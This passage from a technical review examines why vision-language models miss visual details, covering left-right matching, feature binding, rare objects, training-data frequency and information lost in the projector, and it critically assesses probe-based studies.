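Better captions did not fix CLIP's own matching of images to captions. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, SigLIP and a third contrastive model on LLaVA-1.5's training data, adding false captions with "left" and "right" swapped. Afterward, none of the three matched more than 2% of the left–right pairs correctly. The encoders were frozen in this test, but unfreezing SigLIP's did not help either. The researchers did not have the resources to train from scratch or use larger batches, so the test doesn't rule out that better captions would help if used from the start of training.

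Supplying the question made a much larger difference. The researchers turned LLaVA-1.5 into a model that outputs a single vector per image and trained it with a contrastive loss, keeping CLIP's encoder frozen. The model matched 95.1% of the left–right pairs in set A with the question in the prompt and none without it. A single vector can evidently hold the layout if the question determines which details go into it, whereas CLIP has to use the same vector for every question. The crowded-shapes experiment by Michalkiewicz and colleagues fits this explanation, because their probe recovered the target's features only when it could weight the patches before pooling.

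### What the language model can make up for

The language model has its own attention layers, so it can combine patch features that the encoder failed to combine. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, measured how well it can do this. They used 567 photographs in which an animal or a person fills at least a fifth of the frame, with outlines of 2,840 parts such as ears and tails. Using the logit lens, they recorded how high the name of each part ranked at the visual tokens that cover it. Then they blocked attention between the part and the rest of the image, so that a cat's ear, for example, had to be identified without information from the rest of the cat.

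In LLaVA-1.5 13B, blocking attention only in the language model lowered the ranks slightly, which suggests that most of the processing had already happened in the encoder. Blocking it in both the encoder and the language model lowered them sharply. When it was blocked only in the encoder, the ranks recovered most of the way to normal over the layers of the language model. The ranks recovered less in the smaller models.

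The 13B model fully compensated for blocked attention in the last six of the encoder's 24 layers, but not when more layers were blocked. Takishita and colleagues conclude that the first six layers supply something the language model can't replace. But their results better support the middle layers as the source, because blocking the last 18 layers, which left the first six intact, did almost as much damage as blocking all 24.

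This kind of compensation adds no information about the image. The ear's patches still encoded its shape, other patches still encoded the cat's face, and the language model combined them. It could not tell apart a blind pair with identical patch features this way. The test also doesn't involve look-alikes. "Ear" is the right name whichever way the ear points, so a model can do well on the test and still confuse a cat facing left with one facing right.

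### When blurring leaves the answer unchanged

Instead of searching for pairs, a researcher can create them by blurring part of a photograph, and then check whether the encoder's output and the model's answer both change. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, the September 2026 study whose probes came up earlier, does this. If x′ is the image x with the object of question q blurred, the measure of sensitivity is

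VSI = KL( f(· | x, q) ‖ f(· | x′, q) ),

where f gives the model's probabilities for the next token and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

Zhang started with 200 images, half from MMVP and half from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is present. The 83 insensitive images are those with a VSI below 0.05 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The controls are images from the same 200 for which the blur clearly changed the model's probabilities. The table compares how well the probes, which read pooled features, detected the blur in the two groups.

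| Model | Probe accuracy, insensitive images | Probe accuracy, controls | Answers changed by blur, insensitive images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.4% | 89.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4% | 88.5% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74.1% | 88.9% | 8.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.2% | 85.9% | 6.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 78.9% | 90.6% | 10.8% |
| Idefics3-8B | 75.3% | 87.6% | 8.4% |

Zhang concludes that the encoders represent the change and the language models fail to use it. But in the controls, every probe was 12 to 16 points less accurate on the insensitive images, so the blur was harder to detect in the encoder's output for those images. Part of the insensitivity may therefore begin in the encoder.

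Insensitivity to blur is also a poor sign of error. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got only 10.5% of questions wrong on the least sensitive fifth of the images. On MMVP, it made fewer errors on the least sensitive fifth (15%) than on the most sensitive fifth (25%). If a model can tell there is a spoon from a blurred outline or from the bowl beside it, blurring should not change its correct answer. The six models tended to be insensitive on the same images, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang attributes this to contrastive pretraining, but images with helpful context would produce the same agreement.

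### Objects that share features

Two images can also be hard to tell apart because they contain the same features in different combinations. Suppose an encoder represents a red square as r + s, the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square, and a green circle as g + c. An image with both objects is then represented as r + s + g + c. An image with a red circle and a green square has the same sum, (r + c) + (g + s). If the encoder averages its patch features, these two images become an exact blind pair, even though the separate patch features still differ. Keeping each colour with its own shape is called the binding problem.

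Real embeddings are probably not such simple sums. According to *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), linear probes can recover the combinations from embeddings of a single type, such as images, but matching images with text fails. This agrees with the left–right results, where CLIP's encoder preserved a distinction that its text matching missed.

The visual tokens of three open models do have a similar additive structure, as Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. They studied Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B with 36 combinations of colour and shape. For each combination c, they averaged the visual tokens covering the object in many images, subtracted the average μ of all tokens, and scaled the result to length 1:

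v_c = (μ_c − μ) / ‖μ_c − μ‖.

These concept vectors were more similar for two objects that shared a colour or a shape than for two that shared neither. The particular colour or shape made little difference.

To check that the models use such vectors, the researchers replaced one colour's vector with another's in every visual token h of a photograph:

h′ = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B.

The models then reported the new colour, for instance a blue rose instead of a red one, in 85 to 96% of trials. Directions from a trained probe worked in only 3.7% of trials for Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, and in 61% for InternVL2.5. As in the shape-matching task, a direction that a probe can read may have little effect on the model's answer.

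Savietto and colleagues then asked the models whether an image of 2 to 40 shapes contained a particular one, such as a purple heart. They grouped the images by how similar the purple heart's vector was to that of the closest other shape in the image. Accuracy fell as the similarity rose, with correlations of −0.90 to −0.97 when the heart was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. A purple star and a blue heart could make a model miss a purple heart or report one that wasn't there. The correlations are strong partly because they compare averages over groups of images. Images with more shapes are also more likely to include a close match, so crowding may explain some of the effect.

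The visual tokens can contain both the purple star and the blue heart even when the objects' vectors overlap. If the model then reports a purple heart, the error is a utilization failure. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) attributes such errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to interference in the attention step, between objects that share features. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) find that models track objects with an index based on location rather than appearance, and that binding errors occur when this indexing fails. The two faults could occur together, but interference should mostly affect objects that look alike, while a failed index could also mix up objects that share no features.

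## Rare objects

A model can fail to recognise an object that is large, sharp and unlike its neighbours because it seldom appeared in training. The night snake, a small blotched snake from western North America, is one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP's accuracy on night snakes is below 10%, although its average over all the classes is as high as 80%. GPT-4V and LLaVA also failed to recognise the snake in the paper's examples.

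### Three meanings of "the model doesn't know it"

When people say that a model doesn't know the night snake, they could mean any of three faults:

- The feature is missing. The encoder's patch features for night snakes don't differ systematically from those for commoner snakes.
- The name is missing. The patch features differ, but the model has not learned to connect the difference with the words "night snake".
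- The name loses. The model has made the connection, but a commoner name, such as "garter snake", still gets a higher score.

A missing feature is a representation failure, and the other two are utilization failures.

Researchers can test for a missing feature separately from other faults. Suppose a researcher has 500 photographs of night snakes and 500 of garter snakes, cropped so that the snakes are about equally large. The researcher trains a linear probe on the encoder's frozen patch features to tell the two species apart. If the probe fails, but an identical probe separates two common species, the encoder probably lacks a feature that distinguishes night snakes from garter snakes.

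To test whether the model has connected the name with the animal, the researcher records the probability that the model gives to the words "night snake" for each photograph. If it has, this probability should usually be higher for a night snake than for a garter snake. The words are the same for both photographs, so their rarity doesn't affect the comparison.

To test whether the name loses, the researcher compares different names for the same photograph, with and without a correction for how probable each name is anyway. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, used a correction called classifier-free guidance, which ranks the names by

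t · p(name | image, question) + (1 − t) · p(name | question).

With t above 1, the formula penalises names that are likely without the image. Suppose "garter snake" has probability 0.030 with the image and 0.020 without it, while "night snake" has 0.025 and 0.001. Without the correction, "garter snake" scores higher. With t = 2, its score is 0.060 − 0.020 = 0.040, which is lower than the score for "night snake", 0.050 − 0.001 = 0.049.

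The table shows what the tests would find for each fault if the model had to choose between the two names.

| Fault (invented numbers) | Probe accuracy | Pairs of photos in which "night snake" scores higher on the night snake | Night snakes named correctly | Named correctly after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is missing | 50% | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| The name is missing | 95% | 50% | 1% | 50% |
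| The name loses | 95% | 93% | 5% | 90% |

CLIP's low score on the night snake could be due to a poor image vector or a poor text vector for the snake, and the score isn't enough to tell which.

### Frequency in the encoder's training data

The best-known evidence on rarity concerns CLIP-type encoders. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in five large collections of captioned images. An image counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and tagging software also detected it in the picture. The researchers then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. For CLIP, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count:

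A(f) = a + b log₁₀ f,

where f is the number of training images of the concept, A is the accuracy on it, and b is the gain from having ten times as many images.

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 10 points and accuracy is 30% for a concept with 100 images. Accuracy is then 40% with 1,000 images, 50% with 10,000 and 60% with 100,000, so the first 10-point gain takes 900 more images and the third takes 90,000 more. In general, gaining Δ points takes 10^(Δ/b) times as many images. This is a serious problem for rare objects, because over two thirds of the concepts made up a negligible share of the training data.

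The researchers tested two other explanations. Models might do well on common concepts because the training data contains near-copies of the test images. When the researchers removed the 50 million most similar images from a collection of 200 million, accuracy fell, but the trend remained. The same trend appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a different mix of concepts.

Rare concepts may still be harder to recognize for reasons other than rarity. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on Let It Wag!, a test set of the 290 least frequent concepts, than on ImageNet. The set includes the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which closely resemble related species, so some of the drop may come from confusing similar animals.

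Parashar and colleagues separated the effect of a rare name from that of a rare appearance. In their count of training captions, "ATM" occurs ten times as often as "cash machine", the official name of an ImageNet class. Giving CLIP the more common name leaves its image vectors unchanged, so any gain in accuracy must come from the text. Using the most frequent synonym for every class raised accuracy from 68.0% to 76.6% on a set of flower species, and from 62.6% to 66.0% on average over eight datasets. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points.

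The researchers also trained a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features, using the same number of images for each class (about 500), and combined it with the name-based method. If rarity affected only the names, balanced training on image features should have helped the rare classes catch up. On ImageNet, the rarest fifth of the classes had trailed the rest by 9.6 points, and with the classifier they still trailed by 8.9. Over nine datasets, both groups improved, but the gap grew from 13.2 to 16.5 points. Missing features could explain this, but so could noisier training images for the rare classes, since the images were found by searching captions.

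Their results also suggest revising the log-linear rule so that the line flattens for common concepts. When the training collection changed from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which has about five times as many images, the rare ImageNet classes gained 5.8 points and the others 3.2. If every concept became five times as frequent, the rule would predict the same gain for all of them, b log₁₀ 5. Udandarao and colleagues found something similar among larger CLIP models, where scores on Let It Wag! rose 1.58 points for each extra point on ImageNet.

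More balanced data is hard to collect because some things are rare on the web. MetaCLIP, a successor to CLIP, capped each search phrase at 20,000 images, but over half of the phrases turned up fewer than 50.

More recent work suggests that the wording of captions matters as well as their number. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models by their answers and by how well their visual features separate similar categories. They found that aligning visual features with text can make the categories harder to separate when the text is coarser than the categories. A thousand photographs of night snakes captioned "a snake" may therefore do little to produce a feature that distinguishes night snakes from other snakes, since the contrastive loss rewards only differences that help match images to captions.

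### Frequency in the multimodal training data

An object can be common in the encoder's training data but rare in the data later used to connect the encoder to a language model. Zhang, Unell and colleagues studied this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose training data is public. They asked the model to name the object in each photograph, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the name of the object's class. They then trained linear probes on the vectors in the model's last layer.

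| LLaVA-1.5-7B, percentage correct | ImageNet | Flower species | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the name freely | 22.8 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Chooses the best-scoring name, with the correction | 47.6 | 26.8 | 48.8 |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 77.1 | 96.2 | 82.8 |
| Writes the name, after training the projector on labelled images | 85.7 | 97.6 | 90.4 |

The score of zero for cars looks worse than it is, because a correct but general answer such as "a car" counts as wrong. The probe results show that the last layer still contains the information about the classes, but the probes were trained on labelled images of every class.

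The researchers next counted how often each ImageNet class name occurs in LLaVA's training data. LLaVA was correct on 82.7% of photographs from classes named more than 10,000 times, and on 3.0% from classes named fewer than 10 times. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76. The accuracy of CLIP, LLaVA's encoder, did not correlate with these counts, so the photographs of the rare classes were not simply harder.

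After further training on ImageNet labels, LLaVA's accuracy no longer depended on how often a class had occurred in the original data. Training only the projector was enough to get this improvement, so the frozen encoder must already have separated most of the classes. The best explanation for most of LLaVA's errors is therefore that it had not learned to name the classes. Training on captions that mentioned the class, instead of on classification exercises, also raised accuracy, to 92.0% on flowers and 85.4% on cars.

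*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) confirms the gap in 15 somewhat newer models. It turns four datasets, of ImageNet objects, flowers, pets and foods, into questions with five options. The wrong options are the incorrect names that another CLIP model scored as most plausible. Molmo scored 68.4%, while its encoder scored 86.7% by matching images to names. Qwen2-VL had the smallest gap, scoring 4.6 points below its encoder.

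The researchers also retrained LLaVA-1.5 with one component changed at a time. A better language model raised scores by about 7.5 points with the same encoder, so the original had not used all the evidence available to it. A better encoder added 4.5 points, but only 2.8 if the researchers skipped the first training stage, which uses captions. Training the language model along with the projector in that stage added 5.5 points. The amount of training data is therefore only one of several things that determine whether a model learns a name.

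A cleaner test of missing names uses shapes that nobody has named. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested whether models could find the copy of a marked random squiggle among several options. Qwen3-VL-2B matched 29.0% correctly, close to guessing. The experimenters then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma 3 4B to call each squiggle by an arbitrary name. After this training, matching accuracy reached 70.2% with human names such as John and 62.8% with random six-character strings. In their written reasoning, the models named the marked shape and then looked for an option with the same name.

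Zhaoning Zhang disputes one part of the interpretation. He compared squiggles with familiar outlines of the same size and line width, and measured how far the model's answers fell short of a probe at the answer position. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the shortfall differed by only 1.8 points between the two kinds of shape, because the probe and the model both did better on shapes with names. A name thus seems to help the model compare the shapes rather than report a comparison it has already made.

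### When a commoner name wins

The correction for common names gives a rough estimate of how often a model passes over a rare name for a more common one. Zhang, Unell and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 choose the ImageNet class with the highest average token probability. It was correct for 35.3% of photographs without the correction and 47.6% with it. The images, weights and list of names were the same both times, so for a net total of about 12% of photographs, the uncorrected method had ranked the right name below one that was more probable without the image. The gain was larger for cars, from 18.2% to 48.8%.

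The correction still left LLaVA almost 30 points below the ImageNet probe. The correction probably can't help when the name is missing, because the image then doesn't raise that name's score.

Yu and colleagues found that misleading language overrides visual evidence more easily than changes to the image do. This is a practical danger for rare objects. If a user asks "Is this garter snake dangerous?" about a photo of a night snake, the prompt already contains the more common name, and the model's connection between the picture and "night snake" may be too weak to overcome it.

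### Recalling facts from a picture

A model can name an object correctly and still fail to use the facts it has learned about that object. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) tested this in seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families. They wrote two versions of each question, one naming the entity (for example, Stonehenge) and one referring only to "the image". They kept a question only if the model could identify the entity in the picture, answered correctly when given both the picture and the name, and could not guess the answer from an uninformative image.

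The models answered 84.7% of the questions correctly when given the name and an uninformative image, but 42.1% when given the picture and no name. The gap was widest for handwritten digits, where the models had to complete sums such as "the digit in the image + 17". They got 98.7% right when the question stated the digit and 31.3% when they had to read it from the picture, even though they had identified every digit correctly when asked.

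The selection favours the version with the name, because the researchers had already checked that each model could answer the question when it contained the name. That may explain a few points, but is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The entities were mostly common things, such as beetles, baklava and Niagara Falls, so the experiment shows that recall can fail even when an object isn't rare. A rare object may be affected by both problems.

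*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev et al., 2026) reports a similar comparison on four newer open models, with questions about famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings, and about plant and animal species. Gemma 3 12B did best on the famous entities, answering 34.9% of the questions correctly from the picture. Depending on the model, another 14 to 21% of the questions were answered correctly only when the question named the entity. Gemma therefore lost between 29% and 38% of the facts it could produce with either form of question. The same calculation for Llama 3.2 11B, the best model on species, gives 38 to 51%. These losses seem smaller than those in the older models.

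Part of the loss can come from poor identification. Zhang, Unell and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about ImageNet objects, asking, for example, where an animal comes from. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 55.9% correctly when given the object's name and 38.0% when given only the picture. After training on ImageNet labels together with its original data, it answered 49.8% correctly from the picture alone. Better identification thus closed about two thirds of the gap.

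### Species and other rare categories

Vo and colleagues also measured how often a model fails to recognise a species at all. They used photographs from iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife images. For each photograph, they asked the model whether it showed the correct species and whether it showed each of three other species of the same broad type. The model passed if it answered yes for the correct species and no for the other three. A model that answered yes or no at random would pass one time in 16.

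By this measure, failed recognition accounted for only 6 to 26% of the outcomes, depending on the model. In 51 to 64%, the model recognised the species but couldn't answer the question even with the name in it. The test is lenient, however. It supplies the right name, so a model can pick that name even if it would have given a different one in an open question. The three wrong species were chosen at random, so a model could rule out a python and a cobra without being able to tell a night snake from its closest look-alike. The researchers had also removed every question that any of the models could answer without the image, so the remaining questions are harder than ordinary ones.

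Probes on the vector at the last image position could partly predict whether a model would pass, averaging 86.7 on a scale where random ranking scores 74.5 and perfect ranking scores 100. These probes read the language model's layers and predict success, so they don't show whether the encoder separates the species. Yu and colleagues provide better evidence on that because they tested visual features directly, on 13 datasets. In remote sensing, they found that the models mainly struggled to understand the categories and had less trouble telling the images apart, so for specialised aerial images the models lacked names more often than features.

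*Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It tests systems that look up facts about the entity in a picture. Accuracy was 74.3% for entities whose Wikipedia pages get more than 10,000 views a month, and 41.2% for those with fewer than 100. The paper attributes the drop to gaps in the reference collection, because a rival system had almost the same drop. But this doesn't rule out a fault in recognition, since the drop would also be the same if both systems failed to recognise obscure entities.

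*Roboflow100-VL* (2025) tests whether models can locate, not just name, objects that seldom appear in web-scale training data, and reports that leading models perform poorly. Detection requires a box around each object, so an error could come from any of the three faults or from imprecise localisation. Telling these apart would require a probe on the same images.

### Rare, small or out of place

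Rare objects in ordinary photographs are often also small or in unexpected surroundings, and either could lower accuracy without any help from rarity. Unusual surroundings have an effect of their own, according to *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025). For each pair of concepts x and y, the researchers computed the pointwise mutual information,

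PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where p is the share of training captions that mention the concept or the pair. Suppose 1,000 captions in a million mention a snake and 10,000 mention a kitchen. By chance, 10 would mention both. If only one does, the PMI is log(1/10), or −2.3. Because the formula divides by the frequency of each concept, it separates rare combinations from rare objects.

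Accuracy correlated strongly with PMI, both for CLIP and for multimodal models built on it. A model may therefore miss a familiar object in an unusual place, such as a snake on a kitchen floor. A benchmark of rare objects in unusual places will mix the effect of the setting with the effect of rarity.

Size is less of a concern in most of the studies on frequency, since the objects in datasets of flowers, pets and cars usually fill much of the frame. The controls that Udandarao and colleagues describe account for similar training images, but not for the possibility that rare concepts also appear smaller or in more clutter. Zhang, Unell and colleagues guard against this better, because they ran CLIP on the same photographs. If LLaVA's rare classes had been smaller or in stranger places, CLIP should have done worse on them too, but it didn't. The squiggle experiments avoid the problem altogether,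 since the shapes stay the same and only their names are new.

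## What the projector loses

Even if the patch features of the harbour photograph encode the warning sign, the projector can lose that information when it converts the features into visual tokens. How this might happen depends on the projector's design.

### How each design can lose an object

A linear projector multiplies each patch feature x by a matrix W. The vectors that W maps to zero form its null space. Two different features x and x + n become the same visual token exactly when n lies in this space, because W(x + n) = Wx + Wn, which equals Wx only if Wn = 0.

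Take a small projector that turns three numbers into two:

W(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃).

Suppose the feature for a bare patch of quay is (2, 1, 0), which gives the token (2, 1). If a sign changes the feature by (1, 1, −1), to (3, 2, −1), the token is still (3 − 1, 2 − 1) = (2, 1), so no later layer can detect the sign. A lifebuoy that changes the feature by (1, 0, 0) does change the token, to (3, 1).

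The projector can also shrink a change without removing it. If the sign changes the feature by (1, 1, −0.9), the token changes by only (0.1, 0.1), a vector about 8% as long. The projector has lost no information in the strict sense, but the language model may never have learned to detect so small a difference.

A projector that outputs more numbers than it takes in does not necessarily have a null space. LLaVA's 7B version maps the 1,024 numbers of each patch feature to 4,096, so even a linear map of that shape could preserve all the information in the feature.

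An MLP's nonlinear function can also map different inputs to the same output. Many projectors use GELU, which multiplies a number z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its curve dips and rises again for negative inputs, so −0.5 and −1.05 both give about −0.154. But two patch features become the same token only if every hidden unit has the same value for both after GELU, or if the second linear map cancels the differences. With thousands of hidden units, an exact match is unlikely, though a near match is possible.

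Patch merging combines several patch features into one visual token. Gemma 3 averages 16 features, so an object that changes only one of them by Δ changes the token by Δ/16. Averaging also erases the arrangement within the block, since swapping two patch features leaves the average the same. Qwen2.5-VL preserves the arrangement by joining four features in a fixed order before its MLP. However, the joined list has 4 × 1,280 = 5,120 numbers and the token has 3,584, so a linear map between them would have a null space of at least 1,536 dimensions. The effect on real images depends on whether they differ in those directions.

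With learned queries, how much of the sign reaches the tokens depends on the attention weights. If every query gives the sign's patches a combined weight of 0.001, the sign's features contribute almost nothing to any token. Queries learn which patches to weight from the training text, so they may never learn to give much weight to objects that captions leave out. Some information about the sign may still reach the tokens through other patches, because the encoder's attention has already spread it to them.

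### Neighbours before and after

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured what the projector changes in three open models with different designs. Their first measure asks whether images that are similar before the projector are still similar after it. They average each image's vectors into one, find its k nearest neighbours in a collection on each side of the projector, and compute the overlap

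R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k.

Suppose that before projection, the three photographs nearest to the harbour scene show a pier, a ferry and a lighthouse, and that after projection, the nearest three show a pier, a lighthouse and a car park. Two of the three neighbours are the same, so the overlap is 2/3, or 0.67.

The overlap, averaged over three image collections with k set to 10, 50 and 100, was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2 and never exceeded 62%. These figures are the basis of the paper's headline finding that neighbours diverge by 40 to 60%. Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 90% of its neighbours.

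These figures show that the projectors rearrange the images, but a projector can do this without losing information. Suppose three images have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The nearest neighbour of the first image is the second. If a projector triples the first coordinate, the second image moves to (3, 0) and the third becomes the nearest. The first image's overlap for k = 1 is then zero, yet dividing the first coordinate by three recovers every vector.

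To test whether the rearrangement did harm, the researchers used the vectors to search photographs of 200 bird species. The table gives the share of searches that found a bird of the same species among the five nearest images. The last column gives the result of a second test, on patch features.

| Model | Projector | Vectors × numbers in each, before → after | Bird search, before → after | Reconstruction loss |
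|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | Two-layer MLP | 576 × 1,024 → 576 × 4,096 | 21.8% → 17.2% | 0.087 |
| Idefics2 8B | Learned queries | 576 × 1,152 → 64 × 4,096 | 30.8% → 25.3% | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MLP merging four patches | 576 × 1,280 → 144 × 3,584 | 11.7% → 26.4% | 1.069 |

The search got about a fifth worse for LLaVA and Idefics2. (The paper's text gives LLaVA's drop as 41.4%, but the figures in its table work out to 21%.) For Qwen2.5-VL, whose neighbours changed most, the search got much better. Neighbour overlap is therefore a poor guide to loss when comparing models. Within each model, images that kept more of their neighbours did slightly better in the search, with correlations of about 0.1 for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL and 0.3 for Idefics2.

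The choice of distance also affects the result. Ranking the birds by inner product instead of straight-line distance raised Qwen2.5-VL's score before projection from 11.7% to 24.2%, which removed most of the improvement from projection. The features before the projector had therefore held more information about species than the ranking by straight-line distance showed.

### Rebuilding the patch features

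The overlap compares whole images, so it can't locate a lost object. For that, Li and colleagues trained a second network f to reconstruct the original patch features from the visual tokens. For the patch at row i and column j, the loss is

‖ψ(x)_ij − f(C(ψ(x)))_ij‖²,

where ψ(x) is the encoder's output for image x and C is the projector. A patch with a high loss is one whose feature the network could not recover. The networks learned from the photographs of COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and had more parameters than the projectors they were trying to undo.

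The paper uses VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind and partially sighted people, to link this loss to wrong answers. Each question comes with a marked region of the photograph that contains the answer. LLaVA was less accurate when the loss in that region was high, but slightly more accurate when the loss elsewhere was high. Idefics2 was less accurate when the loss was high in either area. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy had no clear relation to the loss. In one example, the correct answer was the fifth number in a photograph, an 8. LLaVA answered 18, and patches covering the 8 were among the ten with the highest loss.

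Captions gave similar results. The researchers scored them with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. LLaVA averaged 87 on the quarter of COCO images with the lowest loss and 74 on the quarter with the highest, while Idefics2 averaged 66 and 41. Across all images, loss correlated weakly with CIDEr score, at −0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2.

This is the most direct evidence that projector loss causes errors, but it has another plausible explanation. Small print and odd close-ups are rare in COCO, so a network trained on COCO will reconstruct them badly. LLaVA may also answer questions about them badly because they were rare in its own training data. The measured loss would then predict errors even if the projector had preserved every detail.

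A high loss can also mean that the reconstructing network failed. The researchers scaled the features by their mean and standard deviation, so if the loss is an average over the numbers in each vector, a network that always output the mean would score about 1. Qwen2.5-VL's network scored 1.069 on COCO and on four other image collections. The network seems to have learned nothing useful, so its loss is very weak evidence about Qwen2.5-VL's projector.

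The reconstruction network's design also affects the loss for LLaVA. A simple MLP reached a loss of about 0.05 on VizWiz photographs, while a larger transformer reached only 0.24 from the same visual tokens. The networks for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL were both transformers, so this design may explain some of their higher loss. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether a high loss comes from a lossy projector or a weak reconstruction network.

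A low loss is easier to interpret, because a network can't reconstruct what the tokens don't contain. On the same reading of the scale, LLaVA's 0.087 means its tokens retain at least 91% of the variation in the patch features. The tokens could still have lost a small sign, since a detail that changes few features contributes little to the average.

### Probes on both sides of the projector

A probe tests for a particular fact instead of the whole feature. Jing and colleagues also trained linear probes to classify images from the vectors before and after LLaVA 13B's projector. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 96.2% on CIFAR10, from 81.8% to 81.0% on CIFAR100 and from 72.0% to 70.8% on ImageNet. The largest relative drop was 1.6%.

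This result and *Lost in Embeddings* appear to conflict because the two studies measure different things. A linear probe, unlike a nearest-neighbour search, has weights that can be adjusted to compensate for stretched or rotated vectors. The probes show that LLaVA's projector preserves what a linear classifier needs to name the main subject of a picture. They provide little evidence about whether it preserves a small object, such as a sign on the quay, because the subject in these datasets usually fills much of the frame and affects hundreds of patch features.

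Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, report much larger losses. Their images vary an object's position, size, orientation and background. The two tasks are to recognise the object from 90 classes and to identify which of eight directions an arrow points in. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes for five of the seven models they tested.

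| Model | Object, before → after | Arrow, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 44.2% → 3.2% | 82.6% → 11.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 40.6% → 14.1% | 91.2% → 20.7% |
| InternVL | 22.1% → 13.2% | 96.4% → 33.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22.2% → 11.9% | 100% → 98.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 44.6% → 65.9% | 100% → 100% |
| Guessing | 1.1% | 12.5% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that most projectors lose information irrecoverably, which is hard to believe for LLaVA-1.5. The arrow probe did no better than guessing on the projector's output, but the complete model, which receives the image only through that output, identified 40 to 51% of the directions correctly according to the paper's main results. Another table in the paper gives its accuracy as 15 to 18%, which would greatly weaken this argument.

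Two other results also count against a nearly total loss. The reconstruction network recovered most of the variation in LLaVA's patch features from its visual tokens. The probe by Zhang, Unell and colleagues could tell flower species apart using LLaVA-1.5's last layer, so the tokens must have carried enough detail to do so. The most likely explanation is that the probes after the projector could not extract information that was still there, perhaps because it was no longer in linear form or the probes had not trained well. The true size of the loss in LLaVA-1.5 remains unknown.

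Qwen2-VL's object score rose by 21 points, so its projector must have made existing information easier for a linear probe to read. Fan and colleagues attribute this to training the encoder together with the language model. This is plausible because joint training optimizes the encoder and projector for their combined output, without pushing the encoder to make its own output easy to read. It would also fit the improvement in bird search after Qwen2.5-VL's projector.

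Depth and object outlines are closer than a class label to the information needed to represent a small sign. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Elevating Visual Perception in Multimodal LLMs with Visual Embedding Distillation*, probed a LLaVA-type model for both. They trained probes to predict the features of specialist depth and segmentation networks from the vectors in each layer of the language model. The predictions improved over the first layers, were best in the middle ones (about 12 to 24) and then got worse. The language model receives the image only through the projector's tokens, so those tokens must have contained depth and outline information that the probes on early layers missed.

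The probes did better when the model also received features from the specialist networks. The usual CLIP encoder and MLP projector therefore deliver less depth information than the language model could represent. But Jain and colleagues did not compare vectors before and after the projector, so the shortfall may come from the encoder.

To test directly whether the projector loses a small object, a researcher could use edited pairs of photographs, with and without the sign, like those described earlier. The researcher would train two equally flexible probes on the same photographs, one on the patch features that go into a visual token and one on the token itself. If the first probe detected the sign and the second failed, even with larger probes and more training data, the projector probably lost the information.

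### Falling entropy

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models*, measure how evenly the vectors spread over the available dimensions. From n vectors v_i, they compute

Σ = (1/n) Σ_i v_i v_iᵀ, ρ = Σ / trace(Σ), H = −Σ_j λ_j log λ_j,

where the λ_j are the eigenvalues of ρ, which add up to 1. H is called the Von Neumann entropy. With natural logarithms, e^H is roughly the number of dimensions that the vectors use to a significant degree.

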